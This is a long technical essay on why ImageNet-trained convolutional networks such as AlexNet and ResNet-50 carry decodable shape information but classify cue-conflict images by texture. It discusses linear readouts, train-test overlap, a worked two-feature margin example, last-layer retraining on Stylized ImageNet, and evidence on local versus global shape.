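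This loss seems to have had little effect on AlexNet's answers. In the supplementary experiment on the random-crop AlexNet, Hermann and colleagues also retrained all three fully connected layers on ImageNet. Shape match was 17.5% with the retrained layers, compared with 18.2% for the single linear classifier on pool3. Texture match was higher with the retrained layers, at 41.2% compared with 36.5%.

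Hermann and Kornblith wrote that the classification layers "remove shape information". A peer reviewer of Hermann and colleagues' paper asked what "remove" meant, since a last layer can't alter earlier representations and can only give one more weight than another. The reviewer also asked why the experiment covered only three layers of AlexNet and two of ResNet-50, and recommended more modest conclusions.

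The researchers replied that they were describing a fall in decodability. Shape was easier to decode from pool3 than from the fully connected layers, and easier from each fully connected layer's input than from its output. They had focused on the last convolutional layer because people most often reuse that layer for other vision tasks, and because it best matches activity in a high-level visual area of the primate brain. In response to the reviews, they added an analysis of every AlexNet layer, but not of every ResNet-50 layer.

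The word "remove" fits pooling, which permanently discards the differences between positions. It fits fc6 and fc7 less clearly, because a nonlinear readout might still find some of the shape information that a linear one misses.

### Familiar photographs and new ones

The 77.9% and 66.2% figures don't show how well the readouts would recognise the shape of an object they had never seen, because most test images probably reuse an object photograph from training. The supplement confirms that each split held out one shape example and one texture example. If that means one per category, as the split sizes imply, a typical test set divides up as follows:

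| Object photograph | Texture picture | Share of test set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | New | 75% | about 362 |
| New | Seen in training | 17% | about 80 |
| New | New | 8% | about 40 |

Hermann and colleagues don't report this breakdown, but an estimate from the image counts allows a worst-case calculation. If the AlexNet shape readout were right on every image with a familiar photograph, those images alone would give it 75% overall accuracy. To reach 77.9%, it would need to be right on only about 12% of the images with new photographs, which is not far above chance. ResNet-50's 66.2% could come from 86% accuracy on familiar photographs and guessing on new ones.

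The true accuracy on new photographs is probably higher than this. AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape 19.3% of the time without any training on cue-conflict images, and a readout trained for the task would presumably do at least as well. The published averages don't show how much better it would do. A nearest-neighbor test in the same paper, which excluded matches between images made from the same source picture, found far fewer shape matches than the readouts did.

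The texture results are much more robust. Even if the texture readouts were right on every image with a familiar texture picture, they must have been right on at least 59% of the images with new texture pictures for AlexNet and 77% for ResNet-50. They were trained on only two texture pictures per category, while the shape readouts were trained on nine photographs per category.

AlexNet's 12-point advantage for shape is therefore weak evidence that it represents shape better than texture. ResNet-50's 15-point advantage for texture is more convincing, because the split probably favored shape. Hermann and Kornblith also trained entire networks from scratch on the same 716 images, and both architectures became substantially more accurate on shape than on texture. They take this as evidence that convolutional networks learn shape at least as easily as texture, but the reuse of photographs could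 also explain it.

Random error is a smaller problem. With 483 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about two percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the images share source pictures and each split holds out only about sixteen object photographs. Reporting each readout's peak accuracy also inflates the scores slightly. Neither effect could explain a score of 66% where chance is 6.25%, but together they make small differences between neighboring layers unreliable.

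### What the shape and texture labels measure

A readout's accuracy also depends on how the images are labelled. The shape label comes from one source picture and the texture label from the other, whether or not anyone can recognise either category in the finished image.

People often can't identify an image's texture. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the answers of participants whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to ignore shape and choose the texture. These participants picked the correct texture only 14.2% of the time, partly because it is hard to ignore shape with only 1.5 seconds to respond. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people in an online survey to name both the shape and the texture of each image. They got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right, and agreed with one another much less about texture. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0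 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The texture readouts scored 65.6% and 80.9%, well above the 42% for people. The comparison is loose, because the readouts were trained on hundreds of labelled cue-conflict images. Still, it suggests that the readouts used patterns that people don't notice or don't associate with the category.

Some of those patterns may not be texture. Burgert and colleagues note that the texture images also contain color and local shapes, such as pieces of outline. An image with a "bottle" texture can contain recognisable parts of bottles. A texture readout could use any of these cues.

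Kim and colleagues found statistical signs of the same problem. They compared networks' accuracy on each category in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on that category in silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape labels mostly tracked accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes, which suggests that the shape cue consists more of local contours than of the overall outline. Accuracy on the texture labels was also correlated with accuracy on these pure shape images, which would be expected if shape had leaked into the texture cue.

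Style transfer can also make an object's shape unrecognisable, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a keyboard with elephant texture. Such images probably lower the shape readout's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the network under study.

Finally, the images were made using style transfer guided by VGG-19, which is itself an ImageNet classifier. AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs and probably learned some similar features, so shape and texture may be easier to decode from their activations than they would be with images made another way. Hermann and Kornblith acknowledge this problem and call for a more natural set of images made without ImageNet-trained networks.

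## Why a network that carries shape still answers by texture

If two features predict the training labels equally well, a classifier can learn to rely almost entirely on the larger one, even though the smaller one is just as easy to read out.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a frozen network reduces every image to two activations, $s$ and $3t$. The shape feature $s$ is $+1$ for a cat's shape and $-1$ for an elephant's. The texture feature $t$ is $+1$ for cat fur and $-1$ for elephant skin. In the training photographs, shape and texture always agree with the label, so every cat has the activations $(1, 3)$ and every elephant has $(-1, -3)$.

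Many linear classifiers separate these two points perfectly. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training image, and its weights are proportional to $(1, 3)$. Ordinary training leads to the same place. With cross-entropy loss and weights that start at zero, each cat pushes the weights in the direction $(1, 3)$, and so does each elephant. The resulting score is

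$$1 \cdot s + 3 \cdot 3t = s + 9t$$

The factor of 3 counts twice, once in the activation and once in the weight. A positive score means "cat":

| Image | Activations | Score | Classifier's answer | Shape readout, weights $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat fur | $(1, 3)$ | 10 | cat | cat |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | $(1, -3)$ | −8 | elephant | cat |
| Elephant shape, cat fur | $(-1, 3)$ | 8 | cat | elephant |
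| Elephant shape, elephant skin | $(-1, -3)$ | −10 | elephant | elephant |

The classifier has a shape bias of 0%, yet a linear readout of the same activations recovers shape perfectly. The weights $(1, 0)$ would also have classified every training photograph correctly. Training produces $(1, 3)$ instead because its margin is larger, about 3.2 compared with 1.

Texture can also determine the answer by being repeated across many channels, even if no single activation is large. If nine separate activations each equalled $t$, the score would again be $s + 9t$. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats size and repetition as two forms of "availability", meaning how easily a model can extract a feature, and distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label.

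*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that, in less artificial settings too, the preference for large margins can make standard training depend on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly.

The example relies on perfectly separable classes. If the classes overlap, cross-entropy has a single best set of weights, and tripling a feature only cuts its weight to a third. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues prove a related result, that linear networks show no bias towards the more available feature. But a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) always favors the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof relies on several approximations, including a very wide hidden layer, but in their experiments too, nonlinear networks were more biased than linear ones, and deeper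 networks more than shallow ones.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on images of a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label. The network favored the circle's color when the circle covered more pixels than the square, even if its color predicted the label less reliably. This result suggests that texture may have the same advantage, because it usually covers a large part of an image.

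Texture is also a good predictor of ImageNet labels. A BagNet can reach 70% top-five accuracy from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the more strongly a shortcut correlates with the true label, the more easily networks learn it.

### Distances between images

Texture also affects distance more than shape does in the example. Two images that differ only in shape are 2 apart, while images that differ only in texture are 6 apart. A cat with elephant skin is therefore closer to an ordinary elephant than to an ordinary cat.

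Hermann and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor test to look for this pattern in real networks. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five images with the closest activations and took a vote on whether these neighbors shared its shape category, its texture category, both or neither. They excluded neighbors made from the same object photograph or the same texture picture, so a match had to come from a different example of the category.

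| Network and layer | Shape only | Texture only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool3 | 10.2% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, layer before the scores | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |

ResNet-50 fits the example well, since the vote goes to texture 14 times as often as to shape. The 4.3% for shape is low but probably better than chance. About nine in ten of the eligible images share neither the test image's shape category nor its texture category, so five neighbors picked at random would almost never produce a majority for shape.

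AlexNet fits less well. Its neighbors matched shape nearly as often as texture, and most matched neither. One likely reason is that pool3 still records where each feature occurs, so two cats in different poses can be far apart. Distances at pool3 don't explain why AlexNet's answers match texture about twice as often as shape.

The training objective matters too. BigBiGAN trains a ResNet-50 without labels, alongside an image generator. Its neighbors matched shape alone 15.9% of the time and texture alone 34.9%.

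A linear readout can decode shape even when an image's nearest neighbors don't share its shape, because the readout can give zero weight to the directions in which texture varies, while a distance counts every direction equally. This is probably part of the reason the shape readout for ResNet-50 reached 66.2% when so few neighbors matched by shape. But the two tests also used different versions of ResNet-50 and different layers, and the readout's training data usually included the same object photograph, which could have helped.

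### Refitting the final layers on ordinary photographs

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Hermann and colleagues retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers from scratch on ordinary ImageNet. Shape bias barely changed, from 30.6% to 29.9%, and ImageNet accuracy was 57.0% both times. If the preference for texture had been an accident of how these final layers were first trained, retraining them might have changed it.

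The two-feature example predicts this. As long as shape and texture agree in the training images, a new classifier trained on the same activations will learn $(1, 3)$ again.

The refitted layers were also trained on gentler crops, which kept more of each photograph. A whole AlexNet trained on center crops had a shape bias about nine points higher than one trained on random crops. Cropping may therefore affect shape bias mainly through the convolutional features, although the two experiments used different crops and different implementations of AlexNet.

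### Retraining the last layer on stylized images

A more informative test is to change the images so that texture no longer predicts the label. In the two-feature example, suppose the new training images pair each shape equally often with each texture. Any weight on texture now reduces the margin for half of the images, so the best weights are $(1, 0)$. Replacing the last layer with one that uses these weights would raise shape bias from 0% to 100% without changing the features.

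Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran the 1.2 million images of Stylized ImageNet through the rest of the network and recorded the 2,048 post-pool activations for each image. They rescaled each activation to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then trained a new linear layer, without regularization, to predict the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Once they had the activations, this took a few minutes on a single GPU.

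They compared the result with networks trained in full on the same kinds of images:

| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Whole network | Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network | Both, then ImageNet | 20.5% | 76.8% |
| Last layer only | Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
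| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gain from training the whole network on stylized images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 10.9 points.

When the training images included both sets, the last layer accounted for much more of the difference, raising shape bias by 9.2 points compared with 13.3 for the whole network. Reweighting existing features can therefore produce most of the modest change from mixed training, but very little of the large change from training on stylized images alone.

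The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ViT-B/16, trained first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one, and fitted a new last layer on both ordinary and stylized images. Its shape bias rose from 36% to 39.9%, and its ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%.

The paper reports these results mainly as shape bias, a ratio that can rise without any gain in shape matches. The ResNet-50 described earlier has a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%. If its texture match fell to 22.7% and nothing else changed, its shape bias would rise from 19.5% to 34.0%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes the same objection, noting that removing texture from the background of cue-conflict images can raise the score while leaving the object's shape intact.

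A network's shape bias can rise even as the network becomes less sensitive to shape. When Kim and colleagues stored ResNet weights at lower and lower numerical precision, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose as ImageNet accuracy fell. On the researchers' own images, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture. The 12.6-point rise with a new last layer is therefore good evidence that changing that layer can weaken the preference for texture, but weaker evidence that it makes the network better at recognising shape.

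### Misweighted features or missing ones

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary networks mostly learn good enough features, but that the last layer weights them poorly. Their best evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was right only 74.9% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Retraining its last layer on a small balanced set raised this to 92.9%.

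They also found that the network treats the two cues almost separately. The score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird on a plain background and for the background alone. This is the same additive structure as $s + 9t$, in which changing the weights alone can change which cue determines the answer.

But the Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Without that earlier training, a new last layer raised the worst-case accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The paper attributes this to the dataset having fewer than 5,000 images, too few to learn good features from. On CelebA, a much larger set of face photographs, last-layer retraining worked well even without ImageNet. Retraining the last layer can only help if earlier training has produced the right features, and the Waterbirds result doesn't show that ImageNet training produces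 the shape features needed for cue-conflict images.

For texture, Kirichenko and colleagues point to the network trained on both image sets and then on ImageNet. It performed better than the standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted images, and Geirhos and colleagues had found that its features transferred better to another vision task. Yet its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly lower than the standard network's. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that it probably has better shape features but that its last layer still favors texture. This is plausible, but the final training on ImageNet could also have changed the earlier layers, and better transfer doesn't directly measure shape.

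The gap between 34.0% and 81.4% suggests that many useful shape features are missing or too weak. Both networks had the same architecture and were trained on stylized images, but training could change the features of only one. A new last layer also can't recover information that average pooling discards, such as the arrangement of parts.

A feature can be weak because its activation is small or because it is noisy. If the shape activation were $0.1s$ with no noise, a weight ten times as large would fully restore it. If it were $s$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the best readout would be right only 69% of the time, and a larger weight wouldn't help because it would amplify the noise too. *Freeze then Train* (2022) similarly reports that networks make less use of noisier features, and that last-layer retraining works poorly when the core feature, the one the task is meant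 to depend on, is only a small part of what the network has learned.

Other studies also find limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups, but the classifiers were still susceptible to spurious correlations. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) selects features from every layer of a frozen network, which usually works better than retraining the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from the deeper layers, so the last layer's input seems to lack only a few useful features.

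However, the 34.0% may underestimate what reweighting could achieve, because Stylized ImageNet is an imperfect training set. Its images have the textures of paintings, so the new layer gets little direct training against mistakes such as classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Some of the original texture may also survive the repainting, since BagNets limited to small patches still reached 10% top-five accuracy on stylized images, where guessing would give 0.5%.

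In the two-feature example, suppose that repainting leaves a fraction $r$ of the original texture, and ignore the texture of the paint itself. The training activations become $(1, 3r)$ for cats and $(-1, -3r)$ for elephants, so the new weights are proportional to $(1, 3r)$. On a cue-conflict image with texture at full strength, the score is

$$s + 9rt$$

Texture still determines the answer if $r$ is greater than one ninth. A network with a new last layer could therefore keep answering by texture even when the shape feature is perfect. Training the whole network can avoid this by shrinking the texture activation itself.

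The results suggest that the last layer is only part of the explanation. It gives texture more weight than it has to, since different weights on the same features reduce the bias. But reweighting has reduced the bias far less than training the whole network on stylized images has, and the evidence that the features are already good enough is much stronger for bird backgrounds than for object shape. A useful further test would be to train a new last layer on images that pair each shape with textures from other categories, and to report shape and texture matches separately.

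### Lost information and wrong final choices

Even if a network's scores contain the shape, its answer may not, because the answer is only the category with the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, separate these two stages in a study of language models, and their reasoning applies equally to images. Let $Z$ be the correct label, which here means the shape category. Let $R$ be the activations just before the last layer, $S$ the scores and $\hat{Z}$ the category with the highest score. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$, in bits, that remains for an ideal observer who knows $R$. Since the network computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$,

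$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

$$I(Z; R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R)$$

The second line gives the information about shape that the network loses when it computes its scores. The difference $H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) - H(Z \mid S)$ is the information that the scores contain but the final choice does not.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two equally likely labels, 0 and 1. The activation equals the label $Z$, and the scores for 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the network always outputs 0. The scores still identify the label, because the second is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. A readout of the activation is right on every one of the network's errors, even though the last layer loses no information about the label.

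The cat and elephant example is similar. Its four kinds of image have scores of 10, 8, −8 and −10, so an ideal observer could work out both shape and texture from the score alone. If the four kinds are equally common, the uncertainty about shape is 0 bits given either the activations or the score, and 1 bit given the answer, so all the information about shape is lost at the final choice.

A linear readout of the score would do worse than the ideal observer. From lowest to highest score, the shapes are elephant, cat, elephant, cat, so no single threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. The last layer keeps all the shape information but makes it less linearly decodable.

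Comparing a shape readout with the network's own answers therefore can't show where the shape information goes. A better test is to fit one readout to the activations and another to the scores, using the same images. Ravulapalli and Chadha did the equivalent with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. Each prompt paired six names with six words, and the model had to give the word paired with one of the names. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the readout from its final activations was right 14.0% of the time and the readout from its scores 18.1%. Their log losses showed no detectable advantage for the activations, but with only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a real difference.

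ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 scores, so it must discard at least 1,048 dimensions, some of which could carry shape. The ResNet-50 readouts of Hermann and colleagues stop at the post-pool activations, which are the input to this layer, so they can't show whether it discards shape information.

Some evidence suggests that shape information reaches the scores. In the networks Kim and colleagues tested, shape match rose from 4% to 20% when only the test categories counted as answers. So on roughly 16% of the images, the shape category outscored the texture category but scored below a category outside the test. Kim and colleagues propose a measure that gives partial credit in such cases by averaging the reciprocal of the correct category's rank among all the scores, so second place counts as 1/2 and hundredth place as 1/100.

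## What kind of shape is read out: category, outline or local contour

The shape label on a cue-conflict image is the category of the photograph that supplied its contours. For a cat with elephant skin, the correct shape readout is "cat". Decoding that label doesn't require information about the animal's outline or how its head joins its body. A pair of pointed ears might be enough, since few of the other fifteen categories have anything similar, and a spoked wheel might be enough for a bicycle. The label also covers very different forms, such as the round shape of a curled-up cat and the long shape of a stretching one.

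The scores of 77.9% for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50 therefore don't show which kind of shape information the readouts used. "Shape" could mean the category that some contours indicate, the region of the image that the object fills, or the arrangement of the object's parts. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, mostly with methods other than the sixteen-way readout, so their results are only indirect evidence about what that readout uses.

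### Category and form

*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of grayscale photographs in which object shape and category vary independently. The first set has 32 images, half of animals and half of other things. Each half includes both long objects, such as a slug or a wooden spoon, and compact ones, such as a guinea pig or a squash. The second has 54 images, with nine shapes in each of six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools.

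The researchers checked the design with a simple classifier that received only the strength of edges at different orientations and rough locations in each image. It identified the form 87.5% of the time in the first set and 69% in the second. Its accuracy for category was below chance in both sets, at 37.5% and 10%. Coarse layout therefore predicts form in these images but not category.

Zeman and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of fitting readouts. For every pair of images, they calculated how different a layer's activations were (one minus their correlation). They also had people arrange the same images by similarity of shape and, separately, by similarity of meaning (category), then measured how well the layer's distances matched each arrangement. A layer that places the slug closer to the spoon than to the guinea pig will tend to match the shape arrangement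 better than the category arrangement. In the first image set, the two human arrangements had a correlation of 0.48, so the researchers used partial correlations to remove the overlap.

They tested four ImageNet-trained networks, including ResNet-50 and CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. In most cases form was already detectable in the first layer, while category was not. The match with category stayed near or below the threshold of statistical significance through most of each network, then rose in the last few layers and peaked in the final one. The match with form rose or fluctuated and then fell towards the end, but it didn't disappear:

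| Network, final layer | Form, first set | Category, first set | Form, second set | Category, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The final layer here produces the 1,000 scores before softmax, so some information about form reaches the scores. This agrees with the evidence from Kim and colleagues that the shape category often scores well without scoring highest.

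These results suggest that a shape label can be decodable for different reasons at different depths. An early layer of AlexNet probably contains little information about whether something is a cat, but the layout of contours may be enough for a decoder to recognise a familiar photograph. A late layer can also contain some category information. Shape decodability is fairly flat across AlexNet's convolutional layers, but its basis could still change gradually from contour layout to category.

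As with the nearest-neighbor test, a readout can find information that barely affects distances, so category may be linearly decodable well before the distances reflect it. The photographs were also gray but still showed surface texture, so a late layer might group the slug with the guinea pig because of their skin and fur. The category information would then come partly from texture. Zeman and colleagues show that the networks represent category separately from form, but not that they infer category from contours.

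### The outline of the object

Islam and colleagues defined shape as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, regardless of its category. They tested whether a small readout from a frozen network could identify which pixels belong to an object. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked the pixels of objects from twenty categories. One readout learned to separate objects of any category from the background, and another learned to assign each pixel a category. Both readouts had either one or three convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters.

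The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in at least one of them, then averages over classes. A mediocre mask score can look better than it is because the mask task has only two classes, object and background. If the object fills a quarter of the pixels, a readout that labels every pixel as background scores 75% on background and 0% on the object, for an mIoU of 37.5%. In the category task, which has 21 classes including background, the same readout would score about 3.6%.

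Islam and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with an untrained one, and with one that they trained for segmentation together with its readout:

| ResNet-50 | Mask, one layer | Category, one layer | Mask, three layers | Category, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 48.0 | 6.1 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 50.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained end to end for segmentation | 80.2 | 62.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

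With the three-layer readout, the ImageNet network closes about 90% of the gap between the untrained score and the end-to-end score on both tasks. This is striking because the network was trained with only one label per photograph and no pixel-level labels.

The three-layer readout is nonlinear, though, and each of its outputs draws on a 7-by-7 block of positions, so it can find some of the outline itself. Going from one layer to three raised the mask score by 9.2 points for the ImageNet network and by 10.0 points for the untrained one. The extra layers helped just as much without learned features, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the readout.

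The one-layer version is close to the linear readouts described earlier. It computes a weighted sum over a 3-by-3 block of positions, with the same weights everywhere in the image. For this version the comparison is 70.6 against 48.0, and the ImageNet network closes 70% of the gap to end-to-end training for masks and 79% for categories. Training on ImageNet clearly makes the object's region more linearly decodable, but the three-layer figures make the network's representation of it look more direct than it is.

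The one-layer readouts also show where in ResNet-50 the information becomes available:

| Input to the readout | Mask | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| All five stages | 77.3 | 52.9 |

The mask score stops improving at stage 4, while the category score gains another 17 points in stage 5. Zeman and colleagues also found that form was available before category. Combining all the stages raises the mask score by almost 7 points over stage 5 alone, so the earlier stages must contain details of the outline that are missing from stage 5 or hard to extract from it. Later stages have more channels and respond to larger areas of the image, as Islam and colleagues note, and this probably accounts for part of the rise in scores across stages.

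These curves look quite different from AlexNet's, where shape was easy to decode from the start, but the tasks are also very different. Matching a familiar photograph under a new texture requires only some distinctive contours in roughly the right place, while marking an object's pixels in a new photograph requires the readout to identify which side of each contour is the object.

Islam and colleagues also fitted readouts to copies of the network saved during its 90 epochs (passes through the training images). After 10 epochs, the mask score was 77.1, or 97% of its final 79.4, and the category score was 52.9, or 88% of its final 60.0. They conclude that the network learns most of its shape information early and continues to add information about category. But the untrained network already scored 58.0 on masks, compared with 6.0 on categories. Measured from those starting points, the network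 had made about 89% of its eventual gain on masks and 87% on categories by epoch 10, so both developed early and category lagged only slightly.

### Finding an outline without texture

A readout can produce a good mask with little use of shape. If it learns that feathers, fur and painted metal usually belong to objects while grass and sky usually don't, it can fill in the object from its surface texture. The outline then falls where the texture changes.

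Two results from Islam and colleagues suggest that this happens in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. On PASCAL VOC photographs repainted by style transfer, its mask score was only 45.7 and its category score 8.5, though some of the drop could reflect the unfamiliar look of the images. A network trained on stylized images did better on both. They also ranked the ResNet-50's units by how consistently each responded to the same shape in different textures, or to the same texture on different shapes. Readouts using only the most texture-selective units segmented objects better than those using only the most shape-selective ones.

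*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* addresses the problem in 25 vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute a list of activations for each. The researchers fitted a linear readout to classify single patches as object ("figure") or background ("ground"), using photographs with one dominant object and leaving out patches that straddled the boundary. They then tested the readout, without refitting it, on copies of the photographs in which random textures or flat colors filled the object and the background.

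On ordinary photographs, the readouts classified between 95.8% and 98.2% of patches correctly. Guessing from a patch's position alone scored 79.8%, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Readouts from untrained transformers did much worse than those from trained ones. With random textures, accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 98.6%, and the best model, a large version of BEiT-3, was no less accurate than on ordinary photographs.

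The baseline is high here too, since a rule that is given the true regions and picks the object by area alone scores 94.4% on the retextured images. Only 16 of the 25 models beat it. The researchers therefore made more images, using random shapes surrounded by background, and chose the shapes' sizes and positions so that simple rules would fail. On these images the area rule scored 66.0%, the position guess 72.1%, and the readouts between 78.7% and 98.6%. Since the shapes were random, the readouts could not have relied on recognising a category.

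The evidence for other cues was weaker. When a curved line divided the image, the best model placed the object on the convex side for 73.0% of patches, and most other models did so for between 60% and 70%. No model treated symmetric regions as objects much more often than chance.

So a linear readout can find an object's region without texture or category cues, at least in some transformers. It's less clear how far this applies to the convolutional classifiers. Several of the transformers trained to recognise ImageNet categories were among the least robust to new textures, including the one with the lowest score, 85.8%. Readouts from early layers did reasonably well on ordinary photographs but fell to about chance on the artificial images, which suggests that they relied on features that merely tend to accompany objects. The early-stage mask scores for ResNet-50 could have the same explanation.

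A mask readout labels each patch or pixel separately as object or background. It can therefore produce a perfect mask, in which a person would see the shape of a cat, even if no part of the network represents that shape as a whole.

### Local contours or the whole arrangement

Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, reviewed the conflicting evidence on shape and proposed two hypotheses to reconcile it. The first is that networks are sensitive to local shape, such as corners and characteristic pieces of outline, but not to global shape, which is how the parts fit together. The second is that networks represent shape in their intermediate layers and discard or downweight it later. The drop in shape accuracy after AlexNet's convolutional layers is part of the evidence for this. The first hypothesis matters more for interpreting the readouts, because it would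 mean that a correct "cat" readout depends on the presence of ears, paws and whiskers, regardless of how they are arranged.

Several experiments suggest that image classifiers rely more on local outline than on global shape. Baker and colleagues cut up silhouettes and rearranged the pieces, which keeps most of the local outline but destroys the global shape. They also gave intact silhouettes a jagged edge, which disrupts the local outline but keeps the global shape. People did well on the jagged silhouettes and badly on the rearranged ones, while AlexNet and VGG-19 did better on the rearranged ones. Baker and Elder flipped the top half of each silhouette and joined it back to the bottom half. This made recognition harder for people but had no effect on the networks, including vision transformers and a ResNet trained on stylized images.

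In another experiment, particularly close to a readout, Baker and colleagues further trained ImageNet-trained networks to distinguish circles from squares. The networks learned the task, but then classified a circle built from small corner-like pieces as a square, and a square built from small half-circles as a circle. A researcher who tested only ordinary circles and squares would have concluded that global shape was decodable. Networks trained on figures built from more varied pieces did classify by the larger figure, but further tests suggested that they relied on how the line's orientation changed along its length. They still treated broken figures like whole ones.

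Silhouettes look very different from ImageNet photographs, so a network might use global shape in photographs but fail to apply it to silhouettes. Jarvers and Neumann tried to get around this by comparing how internal layers represent silhouettes and photographs. They took 685 PASCAL VOC photographs of single, fully visible objects and made three silhouettes from each: an intact one, one with its lower half flipped, and one with noise along its edge. If a layer represents global shape, the distances between its representations of the noisy-edged silhouettes should be similar to those between its representations of the original photographs.

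Their results support each hypothesis for a different kind of network. Purely feed-forward convolutional networks could not integrate shape globally. Networks with recurrent connections, or with residual connections that add a block's input to its output as in ResNet, were weakly sensitive to global shape in intermediate layers but lost that sensitivity later. If so, AlexNet's 77.9% comes from local contours. ResNet-50's pre-pool activations might also contain a little information about global shape. However, the test used distances, and a readout could amplify a signal that is weak by that measure.

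A readout can also learn some of the spatial arrangement of an object's parts itself. It weights each position in pool3 separately, so it can learn to treat an ear-like contour near the top and a paw-like contour near the bottom as evidence for "cat", even if no unit in the network responds to the two together. High accuracy at pool3 or before ResNet-50's pooling step is therefore weak evidence that the network has combined the parts.

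BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 limited to small patches, are a useful control for the role of local contours. Each unit in the last convolutional layer of BagNet-17 can respond only to a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. After average pooling, the activations would show which small contours occurred and how strongly, but not where. Suppose someone fits the shape readout of Hermann and colleagues to these averages. If it were as accurate as the readout of ResNet-50's post-pool activations, contours no larger than 17 pixels would be enough to decode the shape label. Any shortfall would be a rough measure of the contribution of larger structures. The pooling matters because a readout with separate weights for each position could also use the arrangement of the small contours.

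Islam and colleagues estimated how many of a network's 2,048 final channels encode shape by repainting each photograph in different textures and measuring how consistently each channel responded. They estimated 349 for ResNet-50 and 278 for BagNet-17. BagNet-17, which can't detect anything wider than 17 pixels, therefore has about 80% as many "shape" channels as ResNet-50, which can use the whole image. The absolute numbers depend on the method's settings, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Still, much of what this method counts as shape must be local contour.

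Convolutional networks can make some use of how features are arranged. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) trained networks whose units took input from patches 11 to 227 pixels wide. They froze each network and trained a second one on its features, either in their correct positions or in a scrambled order. Scrambling features avoids the false edges that appear when researchers cut up the image. If the second network only collected evidence from separate places, the order would make little difference.

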